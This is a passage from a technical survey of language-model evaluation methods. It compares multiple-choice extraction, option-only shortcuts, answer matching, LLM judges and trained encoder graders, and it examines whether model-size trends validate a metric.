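Requiring a fixed format nearly solves the extraction problem, but Molfese and colleagues found that it can also make the models reason less well. Letting the models reason first improves their reasoning but leads to more misread answers.

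Misread replies can steepen a size trend if small models ignore the required format more often, and can flatten or reverse it if larger models write longer explanations that the program can't parse. Evaluators can check for this by reporting each model's share of unreadable replies and having a person read a sample of them. Likelihood scoring has no unreadable replies, so evaluators need to compare the options it selects with the model's written answers instead.

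### Choosing the nearest option by similarity

Embedding similarity works poorly as a grade for open-ended answers, but it can be useful for identifying which option a model chose. *ABCD* (Nowak, Cadet and Chin, 2026) puts a dash in front of every option instead of a letter. The model reasons, then writes out its chosen answer in full. A small embedding model picks the option with the highest cosine similarity to that answer.

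An example with invented similarities shows why this can work. The correct option is "It lowers blood pressure", and one distractor is "It raises blood pressure".

| Model's answer | Similarity to "lowers" | Similarity to "raises" | Score if similarity is the grade | Score if similarity picks the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It raises blood pressure | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0 |
| This medicine reduces arterial pressure in most patients | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 1 |

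Similarity ranks the wrong answer higher when used as a grade, because it compares two answers with very different wording. Picking an option only requires comparing one answer with several options. The second answer's extra words lower its similarity to both options by about the same amount, so they hardly affect which option is nearer. The high minimum shared by all similarity scores also cancels out, because it is part of both options' scores.

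The task is also easier because the model has seen the options and can copy one. Nowak and colleagues found that changing the embedding model or similarity function made little difference, which is expected if most answers closely repeat an option.

They tested the method on 13 models by moving the correct option to different positions. Across five benchmarks, the variance in accuracy was on average a third of what it was with letters. But on MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, variance fell for only seven of the 13 models. Qwen3-30B showed no average improvement across the benchmarks.

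They also wrote 1,000 questions out of random words, which no model should answer correctly more than 25% of the time. The prompt included solved examples with the correct option in the same position as in the test question. With letters, some models scored above 95% by copying the position. With dashes and full-text answers, several dropped to near 25%, though others still scored around 50%. (The next section covers other option shortcuts.)

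The lower variance means that the method is more reliable, but it can still pick an option the model didn't mean. In the table above, the correct paraphrase is only 0.03 closer to the right option, so a slightly different embedding could match it to a wrong one. Options that differ by one digit or one "not" carry the same risk if the model rewords them. The method is also less suitable for answers written without seeing the options, because it always picks the nearest option, even if the answer means something else entirely. A wrong answer is therefore marked correct whenever the correct option is the closest. The matching model in *ReMedQA*, by contrast, could output that no option fitted.

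## Choosing the right option without answering the question, and grading free text instead

Exact option matching removes the effect of writing style, but a model can still pick the right option without being able to answer the question. If some models do this more often than others, multiple choice can rank a weaker model first, even when the program extracts every choice correctly.

Suppose a model knows a share κ of the answers and picks the correct option on a share *g* of the remaining questions. Its accuracy is

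κ + (1 − κ)*g*.

The usual correction for guessing assumes that *g* is the same for every model, 0.25 with four options. But a model that can rule out options by their length or wording has a higher *g*. Take two models on a four-option test:

| Model | Knows the answer (κ) | Picks correctly on the rest (*g*) | Accuracy | After correction for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 25% | 70% | 60% |
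| B | 52% | 50% | 76% | 68% |

B ranks first although it can answer fewer questions, and the correction doesn't change the order. B scores higher than A once its *g* exceeds 0.375. Ruling out one wrong option on every question it can't answer would raise *g* only to 0.33, but ruling out two would be enough.

### How much the options give away

In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. They used each benchmark's training set, or half of its test set if it had no training set, and tested the model on items it had not trained on.

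| Benchmark | Random guessing (%) | Options only, after training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| HellaSwag (likeliest continuation of a text) | 25 | 87 |
| GoldenSwag (a corrected subset of HellaSwag) | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

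Some cues are easy to see. In one MMLU-Pro question about which cell components bacteria lack, the correct option lists six components and each of the other nine lists three. In another, about a change in entropy, the correct option, "0", is the only one without a unit.

Removing such cues is difficult. GoldenSwag consists of questions selected to be harder for models to answer from the options alone, yet the trained model did better on it than on the original. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to write more distractors, giving questions up to ten options instead of four. The extra options lowered the score from random guessing, but the options-only score rose slightly, from 39% to 41%. This matters for multiple-choice conversion because it also tends to use distractors written by language models.

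These figures measure how much information the options contain, not how much of it models use in an ordinary test. Qwen3-4B learned the patterns in each benchmark through training. Without that training, it scored 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. The entropy question also shows that a model can miss an obvious cue. Gemma-3-27B calculated the entropy gained by the gas, 2.88 J/K, but left out the equal loss by the surroundings. It then chose the nearest number, 3.2 J/K, instead of the one option that looked different from the rest.

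Stronger models can do well from the options alone without any special training. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 55.7% on ARC, a school science test, without seeing the questions. Models did far better on ARC and MMLU when they saw the questions, so shortcuts can't account for their full scores. But on SuperGPQA, some models that answered without reasoning first, including GPT-5 mini, did only slightly better with the questions.

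A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have used its knowledge of the subject to work out the question from the options, rather than exploited a shortcut. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flawed multiple-choice questions, found that models were much more accurate on questions they could also answer from the options alone. However, they were slightly less accurate on questions the toolkit flagged as containing a shortcut than on others.

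### When options help some models more than others

In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of options directly by adding five distractors to each SimpleQA question. They calculated the score each model would get if it kept all its correct free-text answers and guessed at random among the six options on the rest. A model that scored 40% in free text, for example, would get 50%. The models they tested consistently scored higher than this calculation predicted.

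One question asks when South Dakota's legislature introduced a resolution against Governor Kristi Noem. In free text, Qwen2.5-72B wrongly answered February 18, 2021. Given six options, it correctly chose February 24, 2022, and claimed to have confirmed the date on the legislature's website. Five of the options were in February, five were in 2022, and the 24th was the only day that appeared twice. Someone who had never heard of the resolution could find the answer by combining the most common month, day and year. The model may have done something similar, or it may have half-remembered the date and recognised it.

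Liu and colleagues also worked in the other direction, rewriting multiple-choice benchmarks as open-ended questions. Their results for the college-level image questions in MMMU allow an estimate of *g* for each model. The last column treats open-ended accuracy as κ and solves the formula for *g*:

| Model | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) | Implied *g* (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.2 | 59.5 | 49 |
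| GPT-5 mini | 75.2 | 55.5 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.7 | 56.1 | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.6 | 57.7 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 65.3 | 51.6 | 28 |

The last column varies about as much as in the invented example, whereas it would be nearly constant if all five models simply guessed whenever they didn't know the answer. GPT-5 mini led Gemini 2.5 Flash by 5.6 points in multiple choice, which is more than chance would explain on 900 questions, but trailed it by 2.2 points in the open-ended version, which chance could explain. The implied *g* also includes answers that a model recognised but could not produce, and any correct free-text answers that the grader rejected. In the open-ended version, 18% of the questions still give options and ask the model to mark each one true or false.

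Training can raise a multiple-choice score while lowering open-ended accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and compared two versions of the training questions. The figures are averages over four benchmarks:

| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Multiple choice (%) | Open-ended (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.7 | 28.5 |
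| Trained on multiple-choice questions | 47.8 | 24.7 |
| Trained on the same questions, rewritten as open-ended | 46.8 | 34.0 |

Multiple choice ranks the second version first, although that version gives the fewest correct open-ended answers. All three versions have the same size and architecture, so neither can explain the reversal. Similarly, training on vets' replies raised BERTScore and lowered factuality. Part of the open-ended loss may come from lack of practice at writing answers out, but the multiple-choice ranking is still wrong for someone who needs written answers.

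### Video questions without the video

Another test is to ask a model about images or video without showing them, because it shouldn't be able to answer. In *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six video benchmarks, with and without the videos.

| Benchmark | Random guessing (%) | Without video (%) | With video (%) |
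|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 26.7 | 68.2 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 37.8 | 82.6 |

On average, the model kept about half of its accuracy without the video, or 29% of it after subtracting the accuracy expected from random guessing. Some of this comes from common sense rather than shortcuts in the options. For example, "because it is raining" is a good guess for why a man in a video is holding an umbrella. But simple rules that used only the text of the question and options, with no language model, also scored 3 to 10 points above chance.

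In another test, Piercy and colleagues kept the video but removed both the question and the options, so the model had to name a letter without seeing any answers. Accuracy fell to about chance. This rules out a lucky preference for certain letters, but it doesn't show how well the model would do with the options and no question.

In the same study, the ranking of two methods on QBench-Video reversed between formats. Active Video Perception, an agent that searches the video in steps, beat Gemini's direct answers by 77.7% to 74.7% in multiple choice. When both answered in free text, two LLM judges each scored the direct answers higher, by 64.2% to 56.3% and by 60.3% to 51.6%.

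For still images, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, compared how the two formats ranked models on three datasets. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The values were 0.67, 0.52 and 0.09. Ignoring ties, this means that about 83%, 76% and 55% of the pairs were in the same order, where unrelated rankings would agree on about 50%. An LLM judge graded the free text, and the researchers did not systematically check its grades against human ones, so some of the disagreement may come from the judge's errors.

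The layout of the options also moved models up and down the ranking, so shortcuts aren't the only possible cause. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 layouts that differed only in labels and punctuation, such as "(a)" or "A.", and averaged out the effect of option order. On the dataset with the lowest tau, changing the layout moved one model from second-last of seven to first. In some layouts, the tokenizer joins the bracket and the letter into a single token, and four of the seven models lost accuracy when this happened. On another dataset, Qwen2.5-VL-7B beat the 32-billion-parameter version in 7 of the 48 layouts and lost in the other 41.

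The two formats can also produce the same ranking. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) asked six chatbots about one day's news in both formats and compared 850 pairs of answers. The chatbots ranked in the same order in both, whichever model graded the free text. Multiple choice gives the right order when *g* is similar across models or the gaps in knowledge are large, but a multiple-choice score alone doesn't show whether either is true.

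### Answer matching

Removing the options removes the shortcuts, but the free-text answers then have to be graded. Chandak and colleagues recommend answer matching. The tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model receives the question, the reference answer and the written answer, and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Under its instructions, a matching answer must contain everything in the reference but may be more specific, so "Labrador" matches the reference "dog". Numbers must be within 1%.

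The matching model doesn't need to know the answer. An LLM judge without a reference has to work out whether the answer is correct, which can be as hard as solving the problem. With a reference, it only has to recognise a paraphrase. (HELMET's model-based grading of long-document questions also supplies the reference.)

To compare grading methods, Chandak and colleagues used Scott's π, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

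π = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

If two graders each mark 70% of answers correct, they will agree on 58% by chance (0.7² + 0.3²). An observed agreement of 79% then gives a π of 0.5, halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

They first tested the methods on hard problems from MATH, a set of competition maths questions, where a program can check free-text answers reliably. Qwen2.5-7B answered the problems, and π measures agreement with the program:

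| Method | π |
|---|---|
| Likelihood of each option, with no list of options shown | 0.07 |
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Model judges each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as matcher, with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 as matcher, with the reference | 0.98 |

Giving the grader a reference answer mattered more than using a larger grader. A 1.7-billion-parameter model with the reference graded much better than a 671-billion-parameter model without it. A method can also get the average right while misgrading individual answers. The true-or-false method put the model's accuracy at about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but it was often wrong about which questions the model had answered correctly.

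The comparison puts multiple choice at a disadvantage, because the judges and matchers graded the same written answers as the program, while the multiple-choice score came from a separate attempt at each question. A model can get a problem right once and wrong the next time, which lowers π even without a grading error. But in 85% of the disagreements, the model was right in multiple choice and wrong in free text, and random variation between attempts would not be so one-sided.

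For answers in ordinary language, two of the researchers marked about 800 answers from each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Recent matchers agreed with a person about as well as the two people agreed with each other. Judges without references agreed with people less, and multiple choice agreed less still. Over 80% of the errors by two strong judges were wrong answers marked as correct. Because the people also compared answers with the reference, this experiment can't detect cases where the reference is wrong.

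Switching to free text changed the rankings of 17 models. GPT-4.1 nano, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose. Gemma-3-27B and R1-Distill-Llama-70B fell considerably on MMLU-Pro, and WizardLM 2 and Llama 4 Scout fell on GPQA-Diamond. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-32B also fell considerably on the full MMLU-Pro, but not on the subset that people considered suitable for free text. Replacing the matcher changed a few ranks, none by a statistically significant amount.

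Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher, and less with Llama 4 Scout. Most of the cost of an evaluation comes from the tested models' replies, and all 17 models wrote longer replies when they were shown options. They typically solved the problem first, then went through the options if none matched their result.

A larger problem is that many questions have to be dropped. "Which of the following is true?" can't be answered without its options, and other questions have several good answers. Keeping only specific questions with a single answer removed more than half of the two benchmarks. The remaining questions included a larger share of science and maths, and fewer on law, psychology and history. A model that is strong in those last three subjects could rank lower for that reason alone.

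Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving several answers at once. They suggest also reporting a multiple-choice score and being suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher.

Liu and colleagues use a variant that avoids the matcher wherever possible. A language model rewrites each question to ask for a number, a keyword or a true-or-false verdict on each option, which a program can check. Across their four benchmarks, 4% to 28% of the questions still needed an LLM judge. This mixed method graded 98.5% of 600 replies correctly, compared with 97.3% for a judge alone. Most of its errors came from differences in notation, such as a range written with a symbol in one answer and in words in another.

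### When judges disagree

Selch, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *PRISMM-Bench*, defend multiple choice on the grounds that judges of free text are inconsistent. Their benchmark contains 384 inconsistencies that peer reviewers found in AI papers, such as a figure that contradicts the text. For comparison, they had eight models describe some of the inconsistencies in free text, and three LLM judges rated each description from 1 to 5 for how well it matched the known inconsistency. These are the average ratings of five of the models when the judges could also see the relevant part of the paper, with ranks among the eight in brackets:

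| Model | Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge | GPT-5 as judge | GLM-4.5V as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.06 (1) | 2.80 (2) | 3.50 (1) |
| GPT-5 | 2.70 (2) | 2.94 (1) | 3.32 (2) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 2.40 (3) | 2.13 (3) | 2.60 (6) |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 2.26 (4) | 1.98 (4) | 2.84 (3) |
| GLM-4.5V | 2.08 (5) | 1.94 (5) | 2.83 (4) |

The judges used different standards, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B's rank varied by three places depending on the judge. The evidence is mixed for Selch and colleagues' conclusion that judges favour models from their own families. Gemini and GPT-5 each ranked themselves first in the table, but Gemini ranked GPT-5 first when the judges could not see the paper. GLM-4.5V ranked itself fourth in the table and fifth without the paper, about where the others ranked it. Nearly all the shares of good answers are multiples of 2%, which suggests only about 50 answers per model,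 so many of the gaps between models could be due to chance. All three judges agreed on the top two models, though not on their order.

The video study gives firmer evidence that the choice of judge matters. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini rated the same free-text answers from 0 to 100, and their averages differed by up to 14.7 points. When only ratings of 80 or more counted as correct, the share of correct answers still differed by up to 11.9 percentage points. On three of the six benchmarks, the two judges ranked different systems first out of the four. Repeating the same scoring changed the results very little, with a median standard deviation of 0.03 points, so the judges were consistent, but their disagreement means they can't both have been accurate.

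Both judges had the correct option's text as a reference, so a reference doesn't guarantee agreement. The type of answer probably explains much of the contrast with Chandak's results. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific answer and asked for a yes or no. A description of an action in a video or an error in a paper can be partly right, or more or less detailed than the reference, and each judge has to decide how much is enough.

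Using several judges from different developers reduces the influence of any single one. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) takes the majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each of which is given the reference answer. On 200 replies, its scoring matched the majority of human annotators 95.3% of the time, while pairs of annotators agreed 91.9% of the time. Some of those replies were probably easy to grade, because the method also covers multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, where a program usually reads the answer. Three judges also cost about three times as much as one.

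Multiple choice gives the same score every time, but in *PRISMM-Bench*, Gemini 2.5 Flash could pick the correct description 57.6% of the time without seeing any of the paper. Making the options equally long lowered this to 48.1%, and cutting them to short noun phrases lowered it to 38.2%. *PRISMM-Bench* then replaced the sentences with JSON, which put the claim and the evidence against it in labelled fields. This lowered the figure to 34.0%, still above the 25% expected from guessing. Eight researchers scored 27.5% on the original sentences without the paper, so the cues that helped the model did little to help them.

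The JSON format may have introduced a problem of its own. On a subset of about 40 questions, with the relevant part of the paper provided, InternVL3.5-8B and InternVL3.5-38B both scored 76.3% with ordinary sentences. With JSON, the smaller model scored 47.4% and the larger one 71.1%. The smaller model either had relied more on shortcuts or had more trouble reading JSON.

### A small model trained to judge correctness

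Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) show in *BERT-as-a-Judge* that grading doesn't require a large language model, despite BERTScore's failures. They trained an encoder, a model that turns text into embeddings instead of writing replies, to classify answers as correct or incorrect. It has 210 million parameters, fewer than RoBERTa-large, the encoder usually used for BERTScore.

The training data were about a million examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a model's answer and a label. A large language model supplied the labels, and people agreed with 97.5% of those they checked in a sample. The encoder reads all three texts together and outputs the probability that the answer is correct, so it can learn that one wrong word makes the whole answer wrong. BERTScore only averages token similarities, so if "raises" is the wrong verb in "The drug raises blood pressure",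 it gets a fifth of the weight.

The table shows how often each method's grades matched the labels. The comparison program looks for the words "Final answer:" and then applies exact matching, ROUGE or a maths checker, depending on the task.

| Task | Program (%) | Encoder, without the question (%) | Encoder, with the question (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8 | 97.3 | 97.7 |
| Answers found in a passage | 73.0 | 84.2 | 89.2 |
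| Maths | 87.3 | 93.9 | 93.9 |

When given the question, the encoder did about as well as Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-14B used as judges. The version without the question is the closest comparison with BERTScore, because it takes the same two inputs. Its strong results suggest that BERTScore's weakness lies in what it calculates, not in the size or type of its model. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues did not test BERTScore itself, so this is an inference.

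The team tested BLEURT, another encoder-based metric, and it scored only 15.1% on one set of science questions. That figure is weak evidence of how well BLEURT ranks answers, because the team counted any score above 0.5 as "correct" even though BLEURT's scores are not probabilities. The small and large versions got almost identical results on every task, as would happen if both scored nearly every answer below the cut-off.

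Training the encoder took about 20 hours of graphics-card time, and a tenth of the data was enough for multiple choice and maths. Once trained, the encoder grades an answer in about a fifth of a second on a laptop processor. The team tested it mainly in English, on answers that are clearly right or wrong, so it may not work for long explanations. On multiple-choice questions, the encoder identifies the model's choice more accurately than the program does, but it still gives credit for a correct choice that the model reached through a shortcut.

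Its accuracy also varies between the models it grades. On maths, it correctly graded 98.5% of EuroLLM-1.7B's answers but only 81.4% of Ministral-3-3B's. Differences like this can reverse a ranking even when average accuracy is high.

### Choosing between the repairs

| Method | What a high score measures | Main cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Picking the correct option | Writing and checking distractors | Option shortcuts and recognition |
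| Multiple choice with JSON options | The same, with fewer cues in the wording | Converting and checking every option | Remaining cues; trouble with the format |
| LLM judge without a reference | Answers that the judge believes are correct | One call to a strong model per answer | Wrong answers that look right |
| Answer matching | Writing the reference answer in any wording | One call to a small model per answer; fewer usable questions | Valid answers missing from the reference |
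| Rewritten questions checked mostly by rules | Giving a short answer in a set form | Rewriting every question | Unusual notation |
| Trained encoder | Writing the reference answer in any wording | Labelled data and one training run | Answers unlike those in its training data |

For questions with one short answer, answer matching is usually the best choice if people will use the models to write answers. It removes the options, costs little, and has the best evidence of agreement with human marks. The trained encoder suits very large evaluations of the same kind. Multiple choice is better when many different answers would be acceptable, or when scores must stay comparable for years, provided the evaluator also reports each model's score without the question, image or video. If two models swap places between multiple choice and answer matching, a person should read the answers on which the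 formats disagree.

None of these methods corrects a wrong answer key. Piercy and colleagues had people recheck LVBench, a widely used long-video benchmark, and changed the answer marked correct for 20.5% of the questions.

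## Does a ranking that follows model size show that the metric is valid?

Within a model family, a larger model usually knows more than a smaller one, so model size seems to offer an easy check on any grading method. A metric looks sound if its ranking follows model size and suspect if it scores the larger model lower.

Psychologists call this kind of check a known-groups test. To test a new depression questionnaire, they might give it to people with and without a diagnosis and expect the diagnosed group to score higher. The diagnosis must be made without the questionnaire. For language models, parameter count takes the place of the diagnosis.

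Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, use the test openly. Their benchmark has eight tasks on long texts, graded partly by exact matching and partly by a language model. They compared a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, found that the larger ones generally scored higher, and concluded that their way of generating the data was reliable. Their fuller results cover four families and two ways of scoring:

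| Family, smaller → larger model | Average score on long texts | LongScore (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B → 70B) | 36.37 → 52.55 | −17.46 → −22.18 |
| Phi-3 (mini → medium) | 36.78 → 43.28 | −23.85 → −24.65 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B → 3B) | 20.45 → 34.81 | −28.88 → −32.06 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B → 14B) | 39.80 → 40.77 | −30.69 → −31.12 |

Yang and colleagues propose LongScore, the percentage by which a model's score on long texts differs from its score on texts of 2,000 to 6,000 tokens. A value nearer zero is better. The average score ranks the larger model first in all four families, but LongScore ranks the smaller one first in all four. LongScore therefore fails the test used to support the benchmark, which is that larger models should rank higher.

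LongScore may still be a reasonable measure of how much a model's score drops as the text gets longer. Llama-3.1-70B scored 67.5 on short texts and the 8B model scored 44.0, so the larger model's score had further to fall. The size test assumes that the measured ability grows with model size, but the ability to maintain performance on longer texts may not.

Yang and colleagues also checked LongScore on other known groups, pairs that they expected to differ in handling long texts. One pair was NTK and PI, two methods of extending a model's input, of which NTK is the more refined. As expected, NTK came out ahead, by 9.3 points on LongScore and 2.0 on the ordinary average. The gap is wider on LongScore mostly because LongScore divides by the score on short texts, though Yang and colleagues take it as a sign of discriminative power. Both methods scored about 19 out of 100 on short texts, and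 dividing by 0.19 multiplies any gap by about five.

### Why passing proves little

A metric will rank larger models higher if it rewards any property that grows with model size. If the larger models in a family write longer answers, a program that counts words will rank the models by size.

Ranking the larger of two sibling models first is only weak evidence that a metric is valid, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a valid metric passes this test 90% of the time, and a metric that mostly measures fluency passes 70% of the time because larger models also tend to write more fluently. An evaluator who starts out thinking the two equally likely should raise the probability of validity from 50% to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.7), or 56%, after a pass, and lower it to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, after a failure. Testing more families helps to rule out luck, since random ordering would put all four of four pairs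 in size order only 1 time in 16. It doesn't help much to rule out the fluency metric, which will keep passing because larger models tend to be more fluent in other families too.

*PARSA-Bench* (Ranjbar Kalahroodi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) reports a size trend with two possible explanations. It tests audio-capable models on 16 Persian tasks, including detecting whether a speaker mixes English words into Persian. On that task, Qwen models with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters scored 0.42, 0.82 and 0.93, where chance is 0.50. But all the recordings with English words came from YouTube, and all those without came from Common Voice, a public collection of read speech. A model could therefore do well by detecting differences in how the recordings sound. The researchers acknowledge this problem and leave a control for it to later work. The scores could rise with size because larger models are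 better at hearing English words or because they are better at recognising YouTube recordings.

BERTScore can also rank models by size, as it did with four models on the Greek school exams, but it ranked the largest of the same four last on the university exams. The trend can also depend on how evaluators determine which option a model has chosen, a step that has little to do with knowledge. Gemma 3's accuracy in English rose or fell with size depending on how they did this.

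### Sound measures that fail

Requiring scores to rise with model size can also rule out a metric that works. In 2021, Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of a superstition or popular misconception. Larger models tended to give fewer true answers than smaller ones from the same family. The pattern also appeared in multiple choice, so the style of the written answers can't explain it. The researchers argued that models trained to imitate human text also learn common falsehoods, and that larger models imitate better. The finding was real, but it describes the models of that time and may not hold for later ones.

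Even grades given by people can fail to follow model size. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) contains 236 open-ended questions about language and literature, collected from linguists, philosophers and literary scholars. Six of these experts graded the answers of 17 models as 0, 1 or 2. Among the 14 open-weight models, which had from 3 to 671 billion parameters, size did not correlate significantly with the grades. Gemma 4 31B got 51.1% of the available marks, while the far larger DeepSeek R1 got 49.1%.

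The lack of a significant correlation isn't good evidence that size makes no difference. With 14 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.53 to be significant, so a moderate trend could easily be missed. Two of the 14 were base models, which have had no training in answering questions. DeepSeek V3 Base scored 2.7%, while DeepSeek V3, which was built from it and is the same size, scored 40.5%. One very large model near the bottom of the table can hide a trend among the rest. When Foster and colleagues added three proprietary models, whose sizes they had to estimate, the correlation rose to 0.56 and became significant, so the result depended on which models were included, even though the grades stayed the same.

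Comparisons across model families are the least reliable. In *PARSA-Bench*, Gemma-3n-E4B, with about 4 billion parameters, beat Qwen2.5-Omni-7B by 0.86 to 0.79 on multiple-choice questions about Wikipedia passages and by 0.37 to 0.12 at recognising what a speaker wants. *PARSA-Bench* attributes such results to training data and to the part of the model that processes sound. KriKri-8B also led larger models in some Greek subjects, which suggests that training in one language can help a smaller model outperform larger ones.

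Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B model beat the 3B model on 12 of the 16 tasks, tied on three and lost on one (telling formal from informal speech). But some of the wins don't show skill at the task. In identifying the style of a poem, the 3B model's accuracy was 0.60 and the 7B model's was 0.64, which is also the accuracy of always naming the most common style.

### When size is informative

The size test is worth running when the two models come from the same family and the same training recipe, differ greatly in size, and are tested on a task where other evidence shows that larger models do better. The Llama 3.1 models in *100-LongBench* come close to meeting these conditions. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B and scores 16 points higher, so a grading method that reversed the two on the same texts would need explaining. The two Qwen2.5 models' scores differ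 by one point over 4,000 test items, which could be chance.

The training recipe matters even when the developer is the same. On short texts, Llama-3.2-3B scored 51.2 and the older Llama-3.1-8B scored 44.0. The evidence that a task improves with scale also has to be independent of the metric being tested. An evaluator who has such evidence can often check the metric directly, without considering model size.

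### Making answers worse on purpose

An evaluator can check the metric directly by preparing better and worse answers to the same questions and seeing whether its scores fall as the answers get worse.

Yotkova and colleagues did this with their eight classes of answer. Exact answers, paraphrases and different but correct answers share the top rank. The remaining classes, from best to worst, are correct answers with added true information, partial answers, correct answers with added false information, wrong answers, and answers that contradict the reference. A language model wrote the examples for each class. People relabelled 1,638 of them and mostly agreed with the intended class (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

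Leaving out the ties at the top, the classes form 25 pairs with a definite order. BERTScore's average was the wrong way round in 11 of the 25, and BLEU's in 14. CAP, the researchers' own metric, got four wrong. Some neighbouring classes were hard for both BERTScore and CAP:

| Answer that should score higher | Answer that should score lower | BERTScore correct (%) | CAP correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
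| Paraphrase | Partial | 51.9 | 59.7 |
| Different but correct | Wrong | 57.2 | 73.2 |
| Correct with true extras | Correct with false extras | 30.9 | 69.5 |
| Correct with true extras | Partial | 32.0 | 16.3 |

BERTScore's 30.9% is well below the 50% that guessing would give. Failing to detect the false extras can't explain that gap alone, so something else about those answers, perhaps their length, raised their scores.

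CAP's worst result follows from its formula. For the reference and the answer, each rewritten as a statement, a model estimates the probability that one entails the other, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. The score in one direction is

D = P(entails) + 0.3 × P(neutral),

and the two directions combine as

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → answer) + 0.15 × D(answer → reference).

Suppose the question is which metals make up bronze, and the reference is "copper and tin". The partial answer "copper" follows from the reference, but the reference does not follow from it. If the verdicts are certain, its CAP is 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × 0.3, or about 0.90. A full answer that adds a true remark about bronze's melting point entails the reference but does not follow from it. Its CAP is 0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 1, or about 0.41, so the incomplete answer scores much higher.

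The researchers' own data show how this could spoil a ranking of models. People sorted 999 answers from each of three models into the eight classes. Counting the top four classes as correct, GPT-4o was right 83% of the time, Qwen3-8B 81% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 53%. Weighting each class's average CAP by its number of answers gives overall scores of 52.8, 52.4 and 52.5 respectively. So the metric that did best on graded answers can still fail to rank models, even when they differ by about 30 points in correctness. Gemini gave 251 partial answers, which get generous CAP scores, while more of the other models' answers were correct but differed from the reference or added true details. Only one person labelled each answer, so inconsistent labelling may account for some of the 30 points, but probably not for most of them.

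Gharsallah and colleagues tested LLM judges, though not BERTScore, on progressively worse answers. A language model turned each of 100 reference answers into a faithful paraphrase and four versions with more and more facts changed. The researchers used Kendall's tau to measure how consistently scores fell as more facts were changed. Six open-weight judges, each with access to the reference, reached 0.70 to 0.86. Methods that split the texts into claims and check each one, much as *PETQA* and *MÖVE* do, reached 0.94 to 0.96.

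The design favours claim-based methods, because each step changes more facts and these methods roughly count the changes. It also doesn't measure whether the question was answered correctly. For instance, the Independence Day paragraph answers a question about whom the United States won its independence from. The first three damaged versions change dates and other details but still name British rule, and only the last changes it to Spanish rule. A judge that gave the first three full marks would be right about the answer but do badly in the test. To test whether a metric detects wrong answers, an evaluator needs to change the answer itself.

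The opposite control changes the style and keeps the facts. Gharsallah and colleagues leave this for future work, but they note that some small models trained to check facts give higher scores when someone appends an empty phrase such as "the document discusses", and that prompted language models are less affected. For BERTScore, adding a polite opening or a true detail to correct answers would show how much length alone changes the score.

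### Agreement with human grades

Testing a metric on altered answers shows which changes affect its score, but we can only check whether it ranks the models correctly by having people mark the models' real answers. The metric's agreement with people on the ranking can differ widely from its agreement with them on single answers.

In the LALA study, GPT-5.6 Sol also served as a judge and ranked the 17 models almost exactly as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.988. It agreed with them on the order of 132 of the 136 model pairs. On individual questions, the two sets of scores correlated at only 0.62, and a fifth of them differed by at least one point on the scale from 0 to 2. Some of that difference arises because the experts graded replies to the original questions and Sol graded replies to reworded ones, so the study can't show how often they would disagree about the same reply.

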